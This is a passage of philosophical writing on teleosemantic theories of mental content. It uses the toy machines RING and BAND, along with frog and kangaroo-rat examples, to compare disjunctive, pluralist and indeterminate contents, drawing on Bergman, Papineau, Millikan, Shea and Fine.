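In a system with several parts, giving each part a disjunctive content causes a further problem. Shea raises it for the macaques that judged coloured dots, where mixing one state's first candidate with another state's second could leave the monkey without juice even though both states were true. RING can have the same problem. Suppose it has a second state, C, that makes it print its answer, and that each state has two candidate contents:

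- State 30 could represent (a) that the sum leaves remainder 30, or (b) that the sum is 30.
- C could represent (a) that the checker compares only the last two digits, or (b) that it compares whole sums.

Printing "30" earns a reward if both (a) contents are true or both (b) contents are true. If each state instead has the content "(a) or (b)", both states can be correct when RING fails. For example, suppose RING adds 60 and 70 for a checker that compares whole sums. State 30 is correct through (a), because the sum leaves remainder 30, and C is correct through (b), because the checker compares whole sums, but RING prints "30" and earns no reward.

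The number of possible mixtures grows quickly with the number of states. If each of n states has two candidates, (a) and (b), there are 2ⁿ ways to choose one candidate per state, and all but two of them mix (a) and (b). Ten states give 1,022 mixtures. Some may be harmless, but a single bad one allows every state to be true while the behaviour fails.

A defender could instead apply "or" once, to whole interpretations, so that either all the (a) contents hold or all the (b) contents do, which excludes the mixtures. But the disjunction then belongs to the system as a whole, and state 30 no longer has a disjunctive content of its own.

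### Whether learning can exclude disjunctions

Disjunctions can also arise because an animal has several ways of detecting the same thing. In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that learning can exclude such disjunctions. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates the argument with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either the image on the rat's retina or the sound's effect on its ear is enough to produce a state R. R therefore does not represent the image alone or the sound alone, but it could represent "this image or this sound" instead of a snake.

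Now suppose the rat can learn new signs of snakes, such as a smell. Once it learns the smell, the old list of triggers is incomplete, and the new list may become incomplete too. The list is finite at any moment, but no finite list holds throughout the rat's life. Dretske concluded that if R has one content that stays the same over time, that content is the snake.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list of triggers is then complete and R could have represented that list all along. Dretske might reply by adding signs that the rat could have learned but didn't, though Loewer was unsure whether this would work.

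Garson tries to repair the argument by linking contents more closely to functions. The mechanism shared by the whole species has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli learning happens to recruit, and no shared mechanism has the function of producing R in response to one particular list of stimuli. On this view, the list is not R's content even at a single moment, so it doesn't matter that the list eventually closes.

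Schulte (2022) rejects this repair in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, partly because the functions may change as the animal learns. R might represent "image or sound" before the rat learns the smell and "image, sound or smell" afterwards. Dretske's argument shows that no single disjunction fits R throughout learning, but this excludes disjunctive contents only if R's content has to stay the same. The argument also helps little with innate perceptual systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later seems to have stopped treating learning as a general requirement for determinate content.

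Schulte's own solution relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception stable while the stimulus changes. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows. The perception could represent the ball's size or a long disjunction of retinal images, and Schulte holds that it represents the least disjunctive normal cause. Garson thinks this gives the right answer but is ad hoc, because nothing else in the theory requires it. Shea's point about causal explanation could justify the choice, at least in a theory where contents are meant to explain success.

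Learning new triggers would not settle the dispute about RING. If RING learned to read Roman numerals, more kinds of input would lead to state 30, but the state could still represent either the sum or the remainder. For BAND, learning might count against the disjunction. For example, the numbers 40 to 79 might set off its state at first, with feedback gradually shifting this range to 45 to 84 and then to 50 to 89. If one content has to cover the whole period, "from 50 to 89" is the best candidate, since the rewards depend on that range throughout and the learning moves towards it. Schulte's objection applies here too, because the state's content might change along with the numbers that set it off.

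### When a disjunctive content is defensible

Some systems can represent disjunctions. Shea limits the objection from causal explanation to simple systems and accepts that people can think about disjunctive conditions because they can combine concepts. Someone who knows only the last two digits of a sum can think "the sum is 30 or 130". If they then learn that the sum is above 100, they can rule out 30 and conclude that it is 130. The thought has separate parts for the two numbers and for "or", and each part can be used in other thoughts. State 30 has no such parts, so RING cannot use it to reason this way.

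But this does not support a rule that assigns "A or B" whenever structure and success disagree. The person's thought is disjunctive because of the concepts in it, and would be even if structure and success agreed about what each concept represents.

A simpler system could also have a content that we describe with "or", provided it treats both cases alike for a single reason. RING meets this condition once an engineer adds the part that prints a "1" when the machine passes state 99. State 30 then supplies the last two digits of the answer whether the sum is 30 or 130. The same movement around the circle produces state 30 in both cases, and both answers earn rewards. We could fairly say that state 30 represents "the sum is 30 or 130", though "the sum leaves remainder 30 when divided by 100" describes the same condition and makes the single reason easier to see.

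In the modified machine, however, structure and success give state 30 the same content, so there are no longer two contents for a disjunction to join. The original RING also treats 10 + 20 and 60 + 70 alike for a single reason, but only the first answer earns a reward. For that machine, a defender of the disjunctive content has to argue that how a state arises can justify its content even when that content doesn't explain the machine's failures. Neander would accept this, but on Neander's theory the state already represents the remainder, so no disjunction is needed.

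## Assigning several contents at once

The remainder explains why RING treats 10 + 20 and 60 + 70 alike, and the sum explains why only the first answer earns a reward. A content pluralist keeps both explanations by giving the vehicle both the structure-based content A and the success-based content B, each with its own correctness condition.

For 60 + 70, state 30 is then correct as a representation of the remainder and incorrect as a representation of the sum. The same is true of all 100 training answers that earned no reward, while the other 900 are correct under both contents. If a worn part makes RING answer 20 + 30 with state 51, that state is incorrect under both. Pluralism therefore distinguishes a failure caused by a worn part from one that occurs when the circle is working properly, whereas under Papineau's rule both states are simply false.

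### Two contents or one conjunction

Having the two contents A and B is different from having the single content "A and B". The single content is correct only if both parts hold. For RING, it is equivalent to "the sum is 30", so it makes the answer to 60 + 70 false without recording what RING got right. Similarly, an examiner can mark two halves of an answer separately or give one mark only if both are right.

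The difference is easier to see in BAND, where A is "from 40 to 79" and B is "from 50 to 89":

| Number that BAND meets | Single content "A and B" | Two contents, A and B | Does pressing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | incorrect | A correct, B incorrect | No |
| 50 to 79 | correct | both correct | Yes |
| 80 to 89 | incorrect | A incorrect, B correct | Yes |
| Any other | incorrect | both incorrect | No |

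Under pluralism, a state is correct in one respect and incorrect in the other for 20 of the 100 numbers. The conjunction "A and B" makes it incorrect for all 20, so it groups 85, where pressing is rewarded, with 45 and 95, where it isn't. The disjunction "A or B" makes it correct for all 20, so it groups 45 with 60 and 85. No single content can separate all four rows, because a state with one content can only be correct or incorrect.

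Philosophers have defended several views on which a vehicle has more than one content, but not all of these views imply that RING's state has both disputed contents.

### Contents relative to a larger system

In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau considers the possibility that the frog's neural state means different things for different systems. It means *fly* for the prey-catching system, *stomach-filler* for the larger system that also swallows the prey, and *nutrient source* for the still larger system that also digests it. Each system has its own specific function, and the state's content relative to a system is the condition under which the snap achieves that function.

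Papineau thinks a content can explain a good deal even if it depends on how a theorist groups the animal's parts, because we attribute contents to keep track of when behaviour will have certain effects. The frog snaps in the same way whether or not a fly is there. Someone who wants to know whether it will catch a fly needs a different condition from someone who wants to know whether it will be nourished, and Papineau advises both to say which system they mean. He later stopped treating the frog's content as relative to a choice of system, by dividing the larger systems into parts.

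Papineau accepts that the content of beliefs would be relative in the same way if we treated beliefs as parts of larger systems. A belief about possible sexual partners would then be about people with whom one could conceive a child. To keep one content for each belief, he says, we have to insist that only its place among beliefs and desires matters.

All of these contents are success-based, though, and differ only in which success they concern. To get a content about the remainder in this way, RING would have to belong to a system that benefits from the remainder. Suppose its printed numeral controlled a bank of 100 lockers, and the designer wanted it to open the locker whose number matched the last two digits of the sum. Relative to the system that includes the lockers, state 30 would represent that the last two digits are 30, and RING would be right about 60 + 70. Without the lockers,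 Papineau's approach gives state 30 only the content "the sum is 30".

### Contents that depend on use

A vehicle can also have two contents because different mechanisms use it for different purposes. In one of Shea's examples, a firefly's flash means *receptive female here* to other fireflies and *small nutritious insect here* to a predator. In another, a chicken's call warns other chickens of a predator. It also lets the predator know that the chicken has seen it and could easily escape, which saves both of them a useless chase.

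Something similar happens in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Pressure at the worm's front end sets off a reflex that steadies its body. This reflex would interfere with moving forward, so the motor signal for forward movement also cancels it. The same signal means "move the worm forward" to the muscles and "the worm is about to move" to the steadying mechanism. Shea adds that some animals may send a separate copy of the motor signal, in which case there could be two vehicles with one content each.

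The uses can also occur at different times. The same pattern of firing might represent a place when the brain is set up for one task and a past event when it is set up for another, much as "barn" means a farm building in English and a child in Swedish. But Shea is reluctant to conclude that content varies with context. One region of the human brain seems to record the number of things a person has just perceived, whether they were objects, flashes or tones. Shea prefers to say that this region always represents number, because a common record explains how people can compare the number of tones they heard with the number of objects they saw. He also holds that the macaques' colour states keep their content on trials where only motion matters.

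RING uses state 30 only to print "30", so these cases do not support giving that state both contents. They would be relevant if an engineer wired the lockers directly to the circle, since opening a locker and printing a numeral would then be separate uses of the same state.

### Several contents in a single use

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, defends a view that could apply to RING as it stands. A theory of content gives, for each possible content P, a condition C(P) that a vehicle must meet to have that content. Some vehicles may meet several of these conditions. Bergman calls the set of contents for which a vehicle R does so its indeterminacy profile:

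profile(R) = {P : R meets C(P)}.

Bergman illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory, on which a thought represents every fact that helped to cause it. Suppose someone visiting their parents for Christmas thinks that their mother is tall. The mother's height and the visit both helped to cause this thought, so its profile includes both facts. It presumably doesn't include the fact that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, which had nothing to do with the thought. So a profile can include several facts and still exclude almost all others.

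Despite the word "indeterminacy", Bergman takes the vehicle to have every content in its profile. This is a form of content pluralism, because it is settled which contents the vehicle has.

Bergman applies this view to a simplified theory drawn mainly from Millikan's, without claiming that the theory is better than its rivals. On this theory, a vehicle represents every condition that must hold for it to relate to the world as similar vehicles did when they helped the animal's ancestors succeed. When ancestral frogs fed themselves by snapping, there was a speck and the speck was an insect, so the frog's state represents both that there is a speck and that there is an insect. Each content provides its own norm, or standard of correctness. Bergman calls the result a "mosaic" of norms, where each piece is one respect in which a new snap can resemble the successful ones. A snap at an insect resembles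 them in both respects, but a snap at a bit of mud resembles them only in that there is a speck.

If rewards replace ancestral success, RING's state 30 gets both contents, because whenever it earned a reward, the sum was 30 and so also left remainder 30. BAND's result depends on which numbers set off the state. If these were 40 to 79, the machine earned rewards only for 50 to 79, and both "from 40 to 79" and "from 50 to 89" were true each time. If 80 to 89 also set off the state, the machine earned some rewards when the structure-based content was false, so that content does not belong in the profile. Bergman's theory therefore does not support giving a vehicle both contents whenever structure and success disagree.

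The theory also allows unwanted contents. The sum was even whenever state 30 earned a reward, so "the sum is even" belongs in the profile too. Bergman's earlier version avoids this by requiring a different condition for each state in a system, which rules out "the sum is even" because half of RING's states would share it. For the frog, the unwanted content is an image on the retina, which most theorists find implausible. Bergman leaves open whether to accept it or to restrict the theory.

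The argument for keeping several contents is that each rival theory picks out something real. Neander and Millikan identify different norms for the frog's state, and on Bergman's view they disagree only about which norm to call "the content". A pluralist can use both norms in explanations without making that choice. Donald Davidson also held that different interpretations of a speaker can be equally good, but he thought each could describe the same facts completely. Bergman thinks a description that mentions only one of the contents leaves something out.

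Shea calls his theory pluralist because it allows states to have content in different ways. It combines two sources of content, correlation and structural correspondence, with four sources of functions, which gives eight ways of having content. A state that has content in one of these ways may still have only one content. Bergman's theory has one general condition for content but often assigns several contents to the same state. Those contents are closely connected, unlike the unrelated things to which a single neuron may respond.

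### Precedents in Millikan and Björnsson

Millikan's paper on pushmi-pullyu representations begins with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A grocery list can be a set of instructions for a shopper or a record of what the shopper has bought. If the list doesn't match the groceries in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a set of instructions, and in the list when it is a record.

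A pushmi-pullyu representation describes and directs at once, whereas Anscombe's list does only one at a time. Millikan (1995) gives the example of a chair who says "The meeting is adjourned", which both ends the meeting and describes it as over. Human intentions probably do both too, since they direct what people do and describe the future so that people can plan around it. *A theory of representation to complement TEC* (Millikan 2001) holds that the most primitive representations all both state facts and direct action. Shea agrees that the honeybee's dance does both, since it indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there.

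Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that standard teleosemantics would make every representation a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that both describes the world and directs behaviour. As Shea reports the argument, any state that describes the world must also lead to some range of behaviours, so it would direct the animal to perform one or another of them. Shea replies that such a long disjunction would not explain why any particular behaviour succeeds, and that many different states would share the same disjunctive content.

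Even if Millikan is right, her cases give limited support to pluralism about RING. Descriptions and instructions have different functions, so a state can have both without any conflict over what it describes. State 30 may well carry the instruction to print "30", which RING follows for 60 + 70, but the dispute is about whether the state describes the sum or the remainder.

Björnsson's example is closer because both contents are descriptions. Suppose someone judges that rain is likely and takes an umbrella. The umbrella is useful if it rains, whatever the evidence was. Millikan's theory ties content to the conditions for successful action, so it seems to make the judgement about the rain, not the evidence. Björnsson (2018) tries to solve this problem in *Strategic content*. According to Bergman, the solution gives the judgement both a concrete content, that it will rain, and a strategic content,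 that the person's evidence supports rain.

If the evidence was good but the day stays dry, the strategic content is true and the concrete content is false. RING's answer to 60 + 70 has the same pattern. But when someone judges that rain is likely, we don't normally say they were mistaken just because the day stayed dry. Björnsson's view therefore has to explain why people give so little weight to the concrete content when they decide whether such a judgement was right.

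### Truth as all or nothing

Philosophers usually treat truth as all or nothing. If a representation's correctness is just its truth, it makes no sense to call state 30 correct in one respect and incorrect in another.

Bergman replies that contents are true or false, while a vehicle is correct or incorrect under each of its contents. For 60 + 70, the content "the sum leaves remainder 30" is true and the content "the sum is 30" is false. Some philosophers think that only language-like representations can be true, although other kinds can still be correct.

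Bergman admits that this reply leaves something to explain. People attribute truth with sentences, as in "It is true that the shop is shut". This works because the sentence identifies one thing for the speaker to call true. If it had several contents, it would not be clear which the speaker meant. The difficulty is serious for language but not for RING, because a theorist can state each of RING's contents in a separate sentence.

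The problem would also be less serious if people's beliefs, and the sentences that express them, had only one content each. Bergman argues in the earlier article that beliefs do, because people form and use them in so many ways. A frog might learn to ignore any speck that follows the pop of a pellet gun. If its neural state represented specks, learning would have made the frog worse at representing them, even though it had become better at finding food. This counts against *speck* as a content. A belief can also contribute to many different actions, so the conditions for the success of one action can't fix its content. The only candidate left is the condition that helps whatever the person does with the belief. Bergman calls the argument somewhat impressionistic, and concedes that the content of the frog's state might instead change as the frog learns.

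### Choosing a content afterwards

If a pluralist can always choose whichever of two contents fits the outcome, correctness doesn't explain the outcome. When RING gets no reward for 60 + 70, the pluralist can say that state 30 was incorrect because the sum wasn't 30. If a faulty checker rewards RING, the pluralist can say that the state was correct because the sum left remainder 30.

Bergman accepts Egan's idea that researchers choose a content for practical reasons, but adds that the profile limits the choice. Researchers can also compare contents by how often each is true when the state occurs and by how much good a true state does, the two measures in Martínez's analysis. For RING, the remainder does better on the first measure and the sum on the second, so a researcher studying how RING processes numbers would choose the remainder, and one studying its rewards would choose the sum.

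This answers the objection if researchers choose a content before they look at the outcome and then keep to it. If they choose the sum, they must explain the faulty checker's reward by the fault in the checker, which is the right explanation. But including a content in the profile does not require researchers to use it this way, so the objection still succeeds against a theory that lists several contents without a rule for using them.

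The two measures can also show that a content isn't worth keeping. When the numbers 40 to 89 trigger BAND's state, the two contents are true equally often, but a true state does more good under the success-based one. Researchers then have no reason to choose the structure-based content, whether they want to explain the machine's accuracy or its rewards.

When a system has several states, a pluralist also needs Shea's requirement that the states' contents match. Otherwise a researcher could pair the remainder content of state 30 with the whole-sum content of state C, which represents how the checker works. Both states would then be correct for 60 + 70, even though RING earns nothing.

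### Contents that cannot both be true

A vehicle cannot indicate two contradictory conditions, if indicating a condition means making it more likely. For any state R,

P(insect | R) + P(no insect | R) = 1,

so if R makes an insect more likely, it makes the absence of an insect less likely. Bergman accepts this but replies that a profile never contains such a pair, because all its conditions held together when the animal's ancestors succeeded. RING's two contents are both true whenever the sum is 30, and BAND's are both true for the numbers 50 to 79.

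A rule that takes one content from structure and another from success has no such guarantee. Suppose BAND's row gave "from 10 to 19" and its rewards gave "from 70 to 79". The state could indicate both conditions by making each more likely. If all 100 numbers are equally common, each range has a probability of 10%. If the state occurs only for these 20 numbers, that rises to 50% when it occurs. But no number is in both ranges, so the state could never be correct under both contents. Bergman's theory would leave "from 10 to 19" out of the profile, because no number in that range ever earned a reward.

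## Declaring the content indeterminate

A pluralist holds that RING's state 30 represents both the sum and the remainder. One could instead call the content indeterminate, on the grounds that both candidates meet every requirement for being the content and no fact selects one of them.

### An unknown fact or no fact

Calling a content indeterminate is different from admitting ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, but may be able to find out by calculating his body mass index. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could settle the question.

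If RING had trained only on the 900 problems with sums below 100, then on Shea's theory, how the checker works would determine whether the content was the sum or the remainder. Until someone examined the checker, the content would be unknown rather than indeterminate. But if the checker contained only a list pairing each problem with the numeral to reward, and the history of that list favoured neither content, there might be no further fact to settle the question. The content would then be indeterminate.

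It is easy to give up on a question too soon. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable. Many physicists gave up on the question of whether heat is the absence of cold, or cold the absence of heat, after Ernst Mach ridiculed it.

Epistemicists think that vagueness is always a kind of ignorance. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that a person stops being a child on an exact day, though nobody can know which. An epistemicist about content could say that the facts about RING fix what state 30 represents but that we don't know the principle by which they fix it, and no inspection of RING could refute this.

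Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, uses three invented predicates to separate deficient meaning from other things that people confuse with it. Each resembles one of the options for state 30:

| Predicate | Rule for applying it | What Fine calls it | Similar view of state 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice₁ | Applies to numbers above 15 and not to numbers below 13 | Vague | Indeterminate content |
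| nice₂ | Has two separate rules: all and only numbers above 15, and all and only numbers above 14 | Ambiguous | Two contents |
| nice₃ | Applies to all and only numbers above 15 | General | One broad content, such as a disjunction |

No research could reveal whether 14 is nice₁, because the rule for "nice₁" doesn't cover 14. By contrast, a question about nice₃ numbers might be impossible to answer even though "nice₃" has an exact meaning.

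### True on every candidate

Fine's theory of vagueness is the standard source for supervaluation. A vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. We can apply this to a vehicle by treating each candidate content as a way of making the vehicle's content precise.

When RING adds 10 and 20, its answer, state 30, is true on both candidate contents, so it is determinately true. When a worn part makes RING answer 20 + 30 with state 51, the answer is false on both, so it is determinately false. RING answers 60 + 70 with state 30, which is true if the state represents the remainder and false if it represents the sum, so this answer has no determinate truth value. In training, 900 of RING's answers were determinately true, 100 had no determinate truth value, and none was determinately false.

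For BAND, the verdicts are:

| Number that BAND meets | How many numbers | Verdict on the state | Does pressing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 79 | 30 | determinately true | Yes |
| 40 to 49 | 10 | neither | No |
| 80 to 89 | 10 | neither | Yes |
| Any other | 50 | determinately false | No |

The state is determinately true exactly when "A and B" is true, and determinately false exactly when "A or B" is false. Supervaluation therefore doesn't require a choice between "and" and "or", but for 20 numbers the state is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

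Indeterminacy limits how well content explains success and failure. All of RING's determinately true answers earned rewards, but none of its unrewarded answers was determinately false, so misrepresentation does not explain the failures. The problem is worse for BAND, because pressing earns a reward for half of the unsettled numbers. If the numbers 50 to 89 set off the state equally often, every press earns a reward, yet a quarter of the presses follow a state with no truth value. Shea accepts some indeterminacy in the frog's case, between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, but a frog at an ordinary pond would seldom meet something that fits only one of them. Leaving the content open is less useful the more often the candidate contents differ in truth value in cases that affect success.

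#### Indeterminate parts, determinate failure

Supervaluation does better when several states are combined. Fine considers a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indefinite, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of making the words precise lets both apply. The truth values of the parts can't determine this result, because "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" also joins two indefinite sentences but is indefinite. Fine calls such logical links between indefinite sentences penumbral connections.

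The same thing can happen in the version of RING with a second state, C, which represents how the checker works. Because the contents have to match, there are two acceptable interpretations: (a) the remainder and a checker that compares only the last two digits, or (b) the sum and a checker that compares whole sums. If the checker in fact compares whole sums, the results are:

| Problem | Interpretation (a) | Interpretation (b) | Are both states correct? |
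|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 70 | State 30 true, C false | State 30 false, C true | Determinately not |
| 10 + 20 | State 30 true, C false | Both true | Neither yes nor no |

For 60 + 70, neither state is determinately wrong, but it is determinately false that both are right. A mistake somewhere in the system can therefore explain RING's failure, even if we can't say which state is wrong. Giving each state its own disjunctive content ruled out this explanation, because both states then counted as correct. The successful answer to 10 + 20 is harder to explain, because interpretation (a) makes C false even though RING gets its reward.

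Supervaluation also has a logical drawback. For 60 + 70, "state 30 is correct or it is not correct" is true on both candidates, although neither half of the sentence is determinately true. Fine defends this result by comparing it with ambiguity. If John went to a river bank to fish, "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whichever kind of bank the speaker meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Tye's objection that such a sentence is not yet true, but would be if someone first settled its meaning. On Tye's view, a state in RING without a settled content isn't yet correct or incorrect, even when the result is the same on every candidate.

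### Disagreement as evidence

Papineau argued that what the frog represents is indeterminate, but later settled on *fly*. In *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 article, he notes that Fodor expected a good theory to yield *fly*, Millikan was satisfied with *food*, and Neander argued for *small black thing*. Papineau suspects that people have no firm intuitions about the frog because there is no fact about what it represents.

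Fodor had blamed the problem on natural selection, which he thought could not distinguish between descriptions that apply to the same things. Papineau replies that biologists ask why a trait was useful, and so consider only causally relevant descriptions. But more than one description can be causally relevant. In an example he takes from Neander, a trait of a mountain antelope alters its haemoglobin, which improves its uptake of oxygen. This lets it live on higher ground, where it finds more food and so has more offspring. Selection favoured the trait because it had all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's state helps it detect flies by helping it detect small black things.

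Papineau explains this by saying that animals like the frog, which he calls simpletons, are too simple to have states with definite contents. Each of a simpleton's states has a specific trigger and leads to specific behaviour, whereas a person's behaviour depends on how beliefs combine with desires. He adds that real frogs may be less simple, since he has heard that they stop snapping once they have eaten enough flies. RING and BAND are simpletons in this sense because neither has separate states for information and for goals.

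Bergman developed the argument from disagreement in 2021. To choose between theories of content, philosophers need some prior idea of which contents a correct theory should assign. Their intuitions about the frog conflict, so they might look instead to general ideas about what content is for. One idea is that content should make sense of behaviour, which favours high contents such as *food*, and *non-poisonous fly* over plain *fly*. Another is that content should reflect what an animal can tell apart, which favours *dark speck*. Philosophers would have to weigh these ideas against each other, but the two sides disagree about how to do that.

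Bergman thinks the best explanation of this stalemate is that the frog's state has no single content. But the disagreement has limits, since nobody thinks the state represents air-gun pellets or distant helicopters. The disagreement is therefore evidence, at most, of indeterminacy among a few related candidates.

The same stalemate can support other conclusions. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem, and notes that the problem has helped persuade people that a naturalistic theory of content may be impossible. Martínez accepts that intuitions about simple states are too coarse to pick out one content, but still assumes that many mental states have just one. Shea requires contents to explain success and failure, rather than to match intuitions about frogs, and that requirement selects the sum for RING. Bergman's argument therefore works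 only if the job of content is as plausibly to reflect what a system can tell apart as it is to explain success.

Bergman later suggests that researchers choose a single content for practical reasons, which also weakens the appeal to disagreement. If they choose for different purposes, they may not disagree about what the state represents.

### The comparison with vagueness

Indeterminacy would be less worrying if everyday language already contained a harmless version of it. Many philosophers think that vague words are indeterminate in meaning, yet people communicate perfectly well with them. For example, there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but "bald" clearly does not apply to a man with a full head of hair, or to an electron.

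Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's state is similar to the word "bald", because its candidate contents range from low to high, much as the possible cut-offs for "bald" lie along a scale. If a talking frog heard a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a dark speck over there", it could still use the sentence to hunt, though a precise one would be more useful.

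The comparison is imperfect, as Bergman recognised. Which contents count as low depends on the triggers a system uses, whereas "tall" is always measured by height. Some systems also have no single candidate whose truth is enough for everyone to call the state correct. In BAND, for example, 45 satisfies only the structure-based content and 85 only the success-based one. Everyone can still agree that the state is correct for 50 to 79. But if the row gave 10 to 19 and the rewards gave 70 to 79, supervaluation would never make the state true, while "tall" is clearly true of some people.

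The indeterminacy in these two machines also differs from vagueness. It is unclear when twilight begins, so there are borderline cases of borderline cases. BAND's unsettled cases, however, have exact limits, running from 40 to 49 and from 80 to 89. Martínez notes that the indeterminacy in theories like Millikan's would remain even if we replaced every vague term with a precise one. RING's indeterminacy likewise doesn't depend on vague terms, since its candidates contain none.

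By 2024, Bergman had concluded that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon from indeterminate content. Describing the content of "My mother is tall" as indeterminate among "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm", "at least 180.1 cm" and so on requires a list that begins and ends somewhere, but there seems to be no sharp line between the heights that belong on it and those that do not.

Bergman's definition of an indeterminacy profile does not allow the list itself to be indeterminate. If a state met the conditions for having both the profile {P, Q} and the profile {Q, R}, it would meet the conditions for P, Q and R, so its only profile would be {P, Q, R}.

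Millikan explains vagueness without such a list. On her view, a word like "tall" stays in use because it helps people talk about things that are close enough to a certain peak or extreme. How close they must be varies with the context and has no exact limit, so it is unclear whether "tall" meets the condition for meaning "at least 180.0 cm". On Bergman's theory, however, state 30 clearly meets the conditions for both of its contents.

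If Millikan is right, the usefulness of vague words does not show that indeterminate content is harmless. Bergman thinks there is still a separate case for accepting indeterminate content. Whether it is harmless then depends on the system. In BAND, it leaves a fifth of all numbers without a verdict.

### Kripke's unlimited candidates

A far more destructive kind of indeterminacy comes from Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein. Kripke argues that a speaker's intention to go on using a word as before cannot settle what they mean by it, because any future use will fit some rule that also fits all the past uses. His example is "quus", an operation that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 but not for all larger ones. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has done nothing to show that they meant "plus" rather than "quus".

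RING's structure-based content looks a little like this, since addition modulo 100 agrees with ordinary addition whenever the sum is below 100. But the remainder is a candidate because RING's circle works by remainders. Nothing in RING's structure supports "the sum is 30 until next Tuesday, and 31 after that", even if it fits every rewarded answer so far. If fitting past rewards were enough to make something a candidate, every new answer would be true on one candidate and false on another, so supervaluation would leave every new answer without a truth value.

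Fodor turned Kripke's problem into an objection to teleosemantics. Millikan replied, and Bergman agrees, that a content must help to explain past success, not merely fit it. This requirement limits the candidate contents, but it still relies on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones like "grue". Bergman also considers a problem that Martínez raised. Suppose a speck is moving too fast for any frog to catch. Several rules could explain frogs' successes with slower specks but differ about this one, and there are no successes with it to explain. Bergman is more optimistic than Martínez that teleosemantics provides a way to choose among such rules, but does not defend this optimism.

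### Whether richer processing removes indeterminacy

#### Adding desires

Papineau's 1998 solution looks at animals with desires. Suppose an animal wants a fly in particular, as a person might want chocolate and not just anything brown and soft. This desire, together with a certain belief, makes the animal shoot out its tongue. Doing so can satisfy the desire only if a fly is within reach, so the belief represents that a fly is within reach.

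The indeterminacy may return in the content of the desire. Someone who wants food moves an arm, puts a spoon in their mouth, gets food into their stomach, digests it, stays healthy and eventually has children. Selection favoured the desire because it led to all these effects. Papineau excludes the early effects because they depend on what the person believes. If they thought the food was in a cupboard across the room, the same desire would make them walk there. He excludes the later effects because they also depend on other systems, such as digestion. The remaining effect, getting food into the stomach, is the desire's specific function and so its content.

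He contrasts people with imaginary "super-brains", which always choose whatever they think will produce the most offspring. A super-brain would stop wanting beer if it learned that beer reduced its reproductive success. People often keep drinking beer even after learning this, which suggests that they desire intermediate results such as beer and food.

In *Naturalizing the content of desire*, Schulte (2019) argues that naturalists are not justified in assuming that a desire's content is a kind of effect that the desire has the function of producing. According to Bergman, Schulte's discussion gives some reason to think that Papineau has not shown that desires have determinate contents of their own. Bergman's poisonous fly also seems to be a problem here, because if nothing else in the animal is responsible for avoiding poison, the desire's specific function might be to obtain non-poisonous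 food. Bergman also thinks it is too strict to require that a true belief ensure the satisfaction of any desire it combines with.

#### Adding inputs and uses

Bergman's argument that beliefs have single contents relies on two features of beliefs: many combinations of stimuli can lead to a belief, and people can use it in many ways. The argument does not require desires to have contents of their own.

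Either feature alone does less to settle the content. A state with many inputs but one use could still be indeterminate among several high contents, such as *fly* and *non-poisonous fly*. A state with one input and many uses could represent its usual trigger. The frog has little of either feature, since it can get used to a stimulus but cannot learn new ways to recognise prey or new ways to use that recognition. A system needs different contents for a dark speck and a fly to infer that a fly is present from the speck, but a frog that never makes this inference may not distinguish them.

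A second use for RING shows that this may not be enough. Suppose an engineer wires 100 lockers directly to the circle, so that state 30 opens locker 30 as well as printing "30". Printing still succeeds only if the sum is 30, but opening the locker succeeds if the sum leaves remainder 30 when divided by 100.

Papineau's rule selects the condition that ensures success. If the two uses stand in for two desires, only "the sum is 30" ensures that both succeed. Bergman's argument selects a success condition that holds for every use. If that means a condition that every successful use requires, it selects "the sum leaves remainder 30", because the locker requires nothing more. The second use therefore hasn't settled the content. If the engineer also adds the part that prints a "1" when the machine passes state 99, both uses need only the last two digits, and both rules select the remainder. More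 uses make a content more determinate when their requirements agree, but may not when they differ.

### One unsettled content or several contents

Bergman uses "indeterminacy" for having several contents. On this usage, declaring a content indeterminate is a form of pluralism.

Fine's comparison of vagueness with ambiguity suggests that the two can be kept apart. He likens ambiguity to several pictures laid on top of one another, and vagueness to one unfinished picture with notes on how to complete it. On Bergman's account, state 30 resembles the overlaid pictures because it fully meets the condition for each content. Treating it as an unfinished picture requires assuming that a state can have only one content and that the facts do not determine which. *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a view of this kind about words. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that "mass", as Newtonians used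 it, partially referred to two different things, and that no fact decides between them.

The two views also give different verdicts. A pluralist can say that BAND's state is correct only under the structure-based content when the number is 45, and only under the success-based content when it is 85. A supervaluationist says in both cases that the state is neither correct nor incorrect. They can still record which candidate is true in each case, but that record contains everything the pluralist uses.

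Subvaluation, the reverse of supervaluation, makes a sentence true if it is true on at least one way of making it precise, and false if it is false on at least one. RING's answer to 60 + 70 is then both true and false. Subvaluation still groups 45 with 85, although it sounds closer to pluralism. Fine suggests that the dispute between "neither" and "both" may be purely verbal, because what the "neither" side calls "true" the "both" side can call "true and not false".

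Davidson held that if rival interpretations each describe the same facts completely, they differ only in the way 30 °C and 86 °F do. He denied that the existence of several such interpretations makes a speaker's states of mind vague or unreal.

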